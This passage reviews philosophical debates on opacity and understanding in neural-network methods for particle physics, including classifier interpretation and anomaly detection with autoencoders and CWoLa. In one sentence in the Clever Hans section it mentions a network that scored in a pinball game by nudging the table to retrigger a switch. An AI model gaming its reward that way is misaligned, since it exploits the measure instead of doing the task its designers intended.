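Without the mass, the network did no better than chance in the version with equal couplings. In the left-handed version some separation remained, and a linear network, which only adds up weighted inputs, used it equally well (AUC 0.627). Chang and colleagues inspected the planed histograms, noticed the difference in rapidities and found a correlation of 0.90 between it and the linear network's output. When they planed this away too, the AUC fell to 0.532. Boge describes the result as guesswork, which is nearly right, though the physicists leave open how much of the remaining separation is physics rather than noise from the histograms.

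The physicists trained new networks each time, although Boge writes that the network lost the information after training. The original network must have used the mass or something closely tied to it, because no new network came near 0.989 without it. But the new networks' use of the rapidity difference shows only that this information was available, and the original network, which was trained separately, may have largely ignored it. Planing also cannot isolate a single quantity, because reweighting by mass changes the distributions of energies and anything else correlated with mass.

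Boge acknowledges that both physics studies used simulated events whose relevant quantities were already known. Physicists had long used asymmetries like the rapidity difference to study such particles. Chang leaves open whether planing could reveal a new useful variable, and whether the method is systematic or needs physical intuition.

### Whether the two opacities are independent

Boge uses the planing study to argue that what-opacity does not reduce to how-opacity. He counts two features of a process's opacity as independent if researchers can address them with disjoint sets of variables that refer to different features of the process.

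He contrasts planing with a 2017 study by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby, who measured how much information each layer of a network carried about the input and the desired output as training progressed. They found that the layers first gained information about the output and then shed redundant information about the input. Their data were arbitrary patterns of points on a sphere, so the results concerned only the network. In the planing study, the physicists varied physical quantities and measured overall performance without looking inside the network.

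These variables are disjoint, but the criterion is too weak to show independence. The temperature of a gas and the speeds of its molecules are also disjoint sets of variables, yet the speeds fix the temperature. Similarly, anyone who fully understood how a trained network turns momenta into a score would also know which information it uses. Boge himself notes that reducing how-opacity first sometimes helps in finding out what a network has learned.

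His examples do support the more practical conclusion that physicists can learn something about what information a classifier uses without understanding its inner workings, and that researchers who understand training in general may not know what information a particular classifier uses.

### Concept proxies and the Actually Smart Hans

Boge argues that a network that fails without the mass information has at most a substitute for the concept of mass. He takes concepts to be fairly stable but revisable mental representations that can combine with one another. For example, a dog that treats another dog sometimes as a threat and sometimes as a hunting partner seems to combine its concept of that dog with two others. A *functional concept proxy* is anything that plays the same causal role as a concept in a given set of tasks but not in some task outside that set.

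The best evidence for such proxies comes from networks that generate images. David Bau and colleagues found units whose activity matched trees, and when they set these units to zero, trees disappeared from the pictures. Other units produced flaws such as greyish-violet smudges. Boge infers that the network had learned correlations between pixels and had no real concepts, because nobody with a concept of a bed would think of smudges as part of a bedroom.

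Raban Iten and colleagues trained a network to predict the position of a simulated pendulum and forced all the information through a layer of three units. One unit came to track the damping, another tracked the spring constant, and the third stayed almost inactive. The researchers could tell because they already knew both constants and could plot the units' activity against them. For the Z′ classifier, Boge supposes that switching off the right units would have the same effect as planing. That is plausible, but his claim that the classifier contains a proxy for mass rests on the analogy.

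Proxies can mislead when they do not hold beyond a network's training and test data. A network that relies on such proxies resembles Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its trainer. One network scored highly in a pinball video game by nudging the virtual table so that the ball repeatedly triggered the same switch. On a real machine, this nudging would probably have ended the game. A classifier trained on simulated particles with one assumed mass may likewise fail to recognise a particle with a different mass.

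Boge worries about the opposite case, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans problem, where a network succeeds by using real features of the data for which people have no concept. Physicists could then neither say why the network works nor build a theory from what it has learned. Boge and de Regt cite an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who built a set of training images in which a little noise could destroy the only useful features. A network trained on these images did well on ordinary ones, so the features were real regularities, even if people would not pick them out.

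In the Higgs task, the deep network's unexplained advantage over the seven masses could come from a real difference between the decays of Higgs bosons and top quarks. It could also come from a quirk of the event generator or the detector model, because Baldi and colleagues used the same simulation for their training and test events. It would be hard to tell which. Physicists could compare the classifier's scores for simulated and real events in control regions. A good match would make a quirk less likely, but they still wouldn't know what feature the network had learned.

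The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that opaque networks can still lead to justified discoveries, because scientists can use them to find a promising hypothesis and then justify it by other means. This happened in one of Boge's own examples, where a network called SPINN helped astronomers find four new pulsars, which they then confirmed by further observation. A collider search fits Duede's argument less well because the classifier selects the events that serve as evidence, but physicists can still check its efficiency and the expected background without knowing what it has learned. Duede's argument is a good answer to doubts about justification, but Boge is concerned with understanding, and physicists may still be unable to explain what the network found even when an excess is well confirmed.

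### Putting learned features into words

Boge wrote in his 2022 article that scientists have to translate a network's features into concepts themselves, because the networks of the time could not describe in words what they had learned. This is no longer true of deep networks in general, since language models now write fluent explanations and researchers use them to propose labels for the units of other networks. A particle classifier still produces only a score, but another program can suggest a description of the events that activate one of its units.

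Showing that such a description is faithful to the network is harder. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (Kumar 2026) discusses this problem for image classifiers. Heatmaps mark the pixels that matter for an output but don't show what the network recognises there, and explanations in terms of concepts are easier to interpret. Researchers often test heatmaps indirectly, for example by deleting the important pixels and seeing whether performance drops. Further checks have found faithfulness problems despite good results on such tests. Kumar notes that many of these methods do not specify how to reconstruct the network's output from the explanation.

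Collider physics allows a stricter test, because physicists can train a second classifier on only the quantities that an explanation mentions. Suppose someone proposes that the Higgs classifier has learned the seven masses. A classifier trained on those masses alone reaches an AUC of 0.800, against 0.880 for one trained on the low-level features, so the explanation is incomplete. A complete explanation would let physicists reproduce the original scores event by event. High-scoring events don't show which quantities are missing, because events with a large mass also tend to contain energetic particles, and either label would fit. A language model can suggest candidates from the quantities that physicists already use. If no manageable combination of those quantities reproduces the scores, even a fluent explanation leaves physicists with the problem that Boge describes.

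## Searching for particles that no theory predicts

Physicists can train a signal-background classifier only after someone has proposed a particle to simulate. Hundreds of LHC searches for proposed particles have found no firm evidence of physics beyond the Standard Model, although that theory omits gravity and does not explain dark matter. There may be new particles that nobody has thought of. Farina, Nakai and Shih (2018), in *Searching for New Physics with Deep Autoencoders*, therefore tried anomaly detection, searching for events that differ from what known physics predicts without specifying a new particle in advance.

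Boge and de Regt treat an anomaly in particle physics as an excess of events over what physicists expect from accepted theory, so one strange event would not be enough. A search for such an excess still depends on the Standard Model, but it doesn't need a rival theory that describes the excess.

### Flagging what a network cannot rebuild

Farina and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and tries to rebuild it. An encoder turns the n input numbers xᵢ into a much smaller set, and a decoder turns that set into n output numbers x̂ᵢ. Training lowers the average of the squared reconstruction error

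L = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

over a sample of ordinary jets, the kind that light quarks and gluons produce. Each jet was an image of 37 × 37 pixels whose brightness represented momentum, and the narrow layer held six numbers. Six numbers cannot store 1,369 arbitrary pixels, so the network rebuilds well only what is common in its training images. Physicists then flag the jets with a large L.

Simulated top-quark jets stood in for the unknown particle. A top quark can decay into three quarks, which gives its jet three prongs. With a threshold on L that discarded 99 per cent of ordinary jets, the best network for this task kept 19 per cent of the top jets.

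Real data might already contain the new particle, and nobody could remove it before training. Farina and colleagues therefore mixed top jets into the training set. When these made up 10 per cent of the set, the network still kept about 10 per cent of top jets at the same threshold. They describe the performance as barely degraded, which is generous, since the network lost nearly half the signal it had kept when trained without top jets. The selection would still be useful, because it would reduce a sample of 10,000 top jets and 90,000 ordinary ones to about 1,000 top jets and 900 ordinary ones.

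A count of flagged jets means little unless physicists know how many ordinary jets to expect above the threshold. Farina and colleagues suggest looking for a bump in the mass of the flagged jets and estimating the background from jets with masses on either side of it. They tested this with a hypothetical 400 GeV particle that produced one in a thousand of the training jets. Applying the threshold raised the ratio of signal to background from about 4 per cent to about 25 per cent.

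They also trained the network on jets from one event generator and tested it on jets from another, which uses a different model of hadronization. The threshold that had discarded 99 per cent of ordinary jets now discarded 98 per cent, so roughly twice as much background got through.

### Why simple anomalies look normal

Much of the autoencoder's success depended on top jets being more complicated than ordinary jets. Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, trained one network on ordinary jets and another of the same design on top jets. The first picked out top jets with an AUC of 0.912. The second should have picked out ordinary jets, but its AUC was 0.365, worse than guessing.

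This happens because bright pixels dominate the squared error, so training improves those first. In a typical top jet that Finke and colleagues followed through training, the network learned to reconstruct the four brightest pixels very well but ignored most of the dimmer ones.

As an extreme case, suppose a network can rebuild only the two brightest pixels of a ten-pixel image and leaves the rest dark. A simple image has two lit pixels, of brightness 0.7 and 0.3, and the network rebuilds it perfectly, so L = 0. A complex image has five lit pixels of brightness 0.2. The network misses three of them, so L = 3 × 0.2²/10 = 0.012. The simple image looks normal whichever kind of image physicists trained the network on. If the simple images are the anomalies, the search flags the complex background images and misses every anomaly.

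Finke and colleagues tried to make dim pixels count for more by changing the brightness scale before training. Taking the fourth root, for example, turns a pixel 81 times as bright as its neighbour into one three times as bright. The AUCs changed as follows:

| Brightness scale | Finding top jets among ordinary jets | Finding ordinary jets among top jets |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.912 | 0.365 |
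| Square root | 0.919 | 0.566 |
| Fourth root | 0.744 | 0.686 |
| All lit pixels equal | 0.404 | 0.704 |

The fourth root makes the network moderately good at both tasks, but considerably worse at the first than it was. Even this improvement is overstated, because counting lit pixels found ordinary jets at least as well as any network in the table. Finke and colleagues also blurred the images when computing the error, so that a pixel rebuilt one place off added less to it. Boge and de Regt call such repairs quite unsuccessful. That is a little harsh, since blurring combined with the square root gave 0.897 and 0.623, but the result is not a general anomaly detector.

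Physicists also have to choose a network's settings, and Fraser, Homiller and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Particle Physics*, found this hard to do without a signal in mind. They used variational autoencoders, in which the encoder produces a small probability distribution instead of a single point. Training lowers

(1 − β) × (image error) + β × K,

where K measures how far these distributions stray from a standard bell curve, and β sets how much that matters. They trained on ordinary jets and tested on top jets and on jets from W bosons. In one trained network, a different way of measuring the error raised the AUC for top jets from 0.82 to 0.83 and lowered it for W jets from 0.61 to 0.41. When they varied β, the networks that did best on W jets did worst on top jets. The network design that rebuilt ordinary jets most accurately was consistently the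 worst at finding anomalies.

The conflict was only partial. When Fraser and colleagues chose β by the error on ordinary jets alone, one configuration gave the best result for both signals, 0.84 for top jets and 0.65 for W jets. But they could tell it was the best only because they had both signals to test on. Classifiers trained on the signals did better, reaching 0.94 and 0.96.

### The trade-off between robustness and freedom from theory

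Boge, Krämer and Zeitnitz conclude from these studies that there is a general trade-off between "theory-freedom" and robustness, which a workshop programme lists as the subject of their talk (TU Dortmund 2024). The title of their 2026 paper, listed among TU Dortmund's publications, describes it as a conflict between robustness and "model-independence". As Boge and de Regt summarise the argument, a method that starts with little theory is sensitive to the kind of anomaly, the mixture of data and the choice of error measure. Physicists can make it more reliable by using expectations about what the anomaly looks like, but then it is no longer free of theory.

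Robustness is broader here than the stability of a simulated result. Cheng (2022), in *Bridging Machine Learning and Sciences*, asks that an anomaly detector work for a wide range of unseen signals, change little between simulation and real data, and not depend on spurious correlations. Finke and colleagues' network fails the first and third requirements because its error follows the number of lit pixels. The autoencoder did rather better on the second requirement, in the test with two event generators.

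There is also a mathematical reason to expect a trade-off. Without a signal hypothesis, physicists cannot form a likelihood ratio. They have only the probability density of the background, and might flag events where it is low. But this density depends on which variables they use to describe the events. If a quantity u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, no value of it is rarer than another. If physicists record v = u² instead, the density becomes 1/(2√v), which is lowest at v = 1, so the events with the largest u now look the most unusual. Choosing the brightness scale of a jet image is a choice of this kind, and physicists have to base it on some theory, or at least some prejudice.

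Boge and de Regt also claim that anomaly detection with machine learning, at least in its traditional forms, needs a narrow layer, because a network with enough capacity could copy any input and nothing would look anomalous. This is right for autoencoders, but Fraser and colleagues also found anomalies without a network. They chose representative ordinary jets and calculated how much brightness one would have to move, and how far, to turn a new jet into the nearest of them. This method worked about as well as the autoencoders and had a similar problem, since the choices that best described the background were not always best for finding signals. The narrow layer therefore does not cause this trade-off.

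### Comparing a mass window with its surroundings

Another method, CWoLa ("classification without labels"), compares groups of events, so it needs no narrow layer. Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Can Supercharge the Search for New Particles* (2018) illustrates it with animals. If British Columbia has 113 caribou and Washington state has 19, among millions of squirrels in both, a program trained to tell the two regions' animals apart will learn to separate caribou from squirrels without any labelled examples of caribou.

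In a collider search, the regions are ranges of mass. Physicists train an ordinary classifier to distinguish events inside a mass window from events beside it. Suppose a fraction f of the events in the window are signal, there is no signal beside it, and the background has the same features x in both places. The ratio that the classifier approximates is then

p(x | window) / p(x | beside) = 1 − f + f r(x),

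where r(x) is the likelihood ratio of signal to background. This expression rises whenever r rises, so a perfect classifier would rank events exactly as if it had learned from labelled signal. Physicists can keep the highest-ranked events and check whether a bump appears in the window, then repeat the procedure for other windows.

The method is difficult because f is small. With f = 0.01, an event whose features are nine times as common in signal as in background has a ratio of only 1.08. A classifier trained on equal numbers from the two regions would ideally give it a score of 0.52, whereas one trained on labelled signal and background would give 0.90. The network has to detect this slight difference amid chance fluctuations, and if there is too little signal, it will learn the fluctuations instead. Physicists must therefore score events that they did not use for training, or the method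 could create a bump from noise.

CWoLa is a counterexample to the claim about the narrow layer if that claim covers all machine-learning searches. But it fits the trade-off well. Physicists using it assume that the new particle produces a bump in mass and that the other features of the background hardly change with mass. They also choose which features to include. These assumptions are far weaker than a full theory of the particle, but the search would miss a signal spread evenly over all masses.

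ATLAS has used the method on real collisions in a weakly supervised search for particles that decay into two jets. The search, which *Optimal Transport Event Representation for Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites, found no significant excess. A 2024 CMS search that combined several anomaly-detection methods in events with two jets found none either.

The same idea matters even more in the trigger, which discards most events. *Exploring Optimal Transport for Event-Level Anomaly Detection at the Large Hadron Collider* (2024) cites a 2023 test of an anomaly-detecting neural network in CMS trigger hardware. CMS has since developed two such triggers, AXOL1TL, which works with reconstructed particles, and CICADA, which works with energy deposits in the calorimeter. They can save events that physicists would not have known to keep based on any existing hypothesis. But a bias like the one Finke and colleagues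 found would do more damage here than in a later analysis, because the trigger would permanently discard an anomaly that looked too simple.

An excess may also come from the equipment. The ATLAS physicist Till Eifert asked in Nautilus whether an anomaly would be new physics or "something funny that went on with the detector". His question is fair because CMS physicists have also built an autoencoder to monitor the quality of data from their calorimeter.

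The philosopher Adam Koberinski nevertheless considers unsupervised anomaly detection a promising indirect route to new physics, partly because it does not need ever higher collision energies. The trade-off doesn't contradict this, since a search that covers many possible particles can be worth doing even if it doesn't cover all of them.

### Discovery without understanding

According to Boge's 2022 article, a discovery of this kind would be hardest to understand if physicists were exploring without strong guidance from theory, an unsupervised model (one trained without labels) revealed something unexpected, and explaining it required radically new concepts. He does not claim that this must happen, or that understanding is easy whenever one condition is missing.

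Particle physics has had surprises before, such as the muon, which prompted the physicist Isidor Isaac Rabi to ask, "Who ordered that?" New concepts can also take a long time to develop. Michael Faraday needed about two decades to fully develop the idea of magnetic lines of force. In an unsupervised search, physicists have no signal hypothesis to connect the network's output to a physical mechanism, and they may not know what information the network has learned to use.

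The argument depends mostly on the fourth condition. Rabi's question had nothing to do with neural networks. An anomaly search also gives physicists a set of events they can study with ordinary tools. They could measure the mass at which the excess appears, count the prongs in the jets and see whether other kinds of decay show an excess at the same mass. Boge accepts that they could try to fit existing theories to the finding or re-examine the background. The network's opacity would make this harder, but the main problem would arise if the measurements fitted no available concept.

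Boge and de Regt also acknowledge that the trade-off makes this scenario less likely. If a search works only when physicists build in expectations about the signal, they will probably understand some of what it finds.

### Whether the network itself must be intelligible

De Regt's account gives a more exact sense of what would be missing. De Regt holds that understanding requires an explanation that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent. Intelligibility is the value that scientists attach to the qualities that make a theory usable, so it depends on their skills and background as well as on the theory. They need it because they cannot simply deduce a model from a theory, but have to judge which approximations and idealisations are suitable.

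De Regt's test of intelligibility is whether one can see qualitative consequences without an exact calculation. Passing it is sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary. The mass formula for two photons passes easily because, for given photon energies, a heavier parent particle means a wider angle between the photons. A large reconstruction error supports no comparable expectation about an unknown particle.

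The philosophers Kästner and Crook, writing about deep learning in neuroscience, object that such arguments confuse understanding a model with using it to understand a phenomenon. In their view, people understand a phenomenon when they grasp it qualitatively, can roughly predict it and can intervene in it. Kästner and Crook also hold that people often rely on facts from outside any single model, and that they may learn more from partly understanding a complex, accurate model than from fully understanding a simple, inaccurate one.

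Boge and de Regt accept most of this, but reply that once a model becomes a complete black box, people lose their qualitative grasp of the phenomenon as well. They also describe a virtuous circle in which scientists use intelligible theories to build explanations, then use the understanding they gain to extend the theories.

The reply works for an imagined scientist who has only the network. Physicists with an anomalous excess could also change the selection or collect data at another energy, and neither requires the network to be intelligible. Kästner and Crook therefore have a point about the network, but physicists would still need an intelligible theory to reach understanding in de Regt's sense.

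### Two proposed remedies

Boge and de Regt's first remedy is to build theory into the network, for example by replacing part of it with a known equation or by using a physical model to shape its error measure. They support this with the "no free lunch" theorems, which on one interpretation imply that no learning algorithm does better than guessing unless it has a bias towards particular solutions. They note that the theorems do not strictly apply to autoencoders. Physicists would understand the resulting discoveries more easily, but Boge and de Regt conclude that the method would no longer be anomaly detection, because the signals would agree with a theory physicists already had.

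This conclusion is too strict. CWoLa assumes that a new particle would produce a bump in the mass spectrum, but not what the particle is or how it interacts. A discovery made this way could contradict the Standard Model, and physicists would already know roughly the new particle's mass.

Boge and de Regt also suggest using many autoencoders, each trained with a different theoretical scenario in mind. This would widen the search, but it would also raise the chance of a false alarm, which they don't mention. If each of 100 independent searches has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. Physicists would have to demand a larger excess before they believed any single result.

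The second remedy is to find out whether a machine can pass its understanding to people. Boge and de Regt take up a test that Mario Krenn and colleagues proposed in 2022. A teacher, human or artificial, explains a theory to a human student, and a referee questions the teacher and student separately. If the referee cannot tell whose explanations are better, the teacher counts as having understood the theory. Kristian Barman and colleagues, including de Regt, add a way of grading the answers. "What" questions test for information about a phenomenon, "why" questions for explanations, and "what if" questions for the ability to work out what would happen in other circumstances.

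Such a test suits a language model better than an autoencoder, whose only output is a rebuilt image. Boge and de Regt therefore expect that language models would have to work with other networks. A student can learn a false explanation perfectly well, though, and for a new particle the referee would not know the right answers. "What if" questions would be the most useful, because physicists could check some of the answers by experiment. If the teacher's answer was that the particle should also decay into two photons, physicists could look for a bump at the same mass in photon pairs. Finding one would support the explanation, whether or not it described what the network had learned.

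In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge still separates prediction from understanding. For example, AlphaFold2 has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, but the mechanisms by which proteins fold remain in question. He also still regards ignorance of what a network has learned as a kind of opacity that is new with AI. Drawing on work with Paul Grünke, he adds that opaque methods in general are not new in science, and compares AI with measuring instruments. Even manufacturers know only up to a point how their instruments work, and combining parts from several makers adds uncertainty.

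The comparison suits anomaly detection. Physicists test an instrument on known inputs, and Finke and colleagues did much the same when they swapped top jets and ordinary jets. They found the network's bias without interpreting its weights. However, the maker of a pressure gauge knows it is supposed to measure pressure, whereas an autoencoder's reconstruction error does not correspond to any physical quantity its designers chose. In this case, it partly measured how many pixels were lit.
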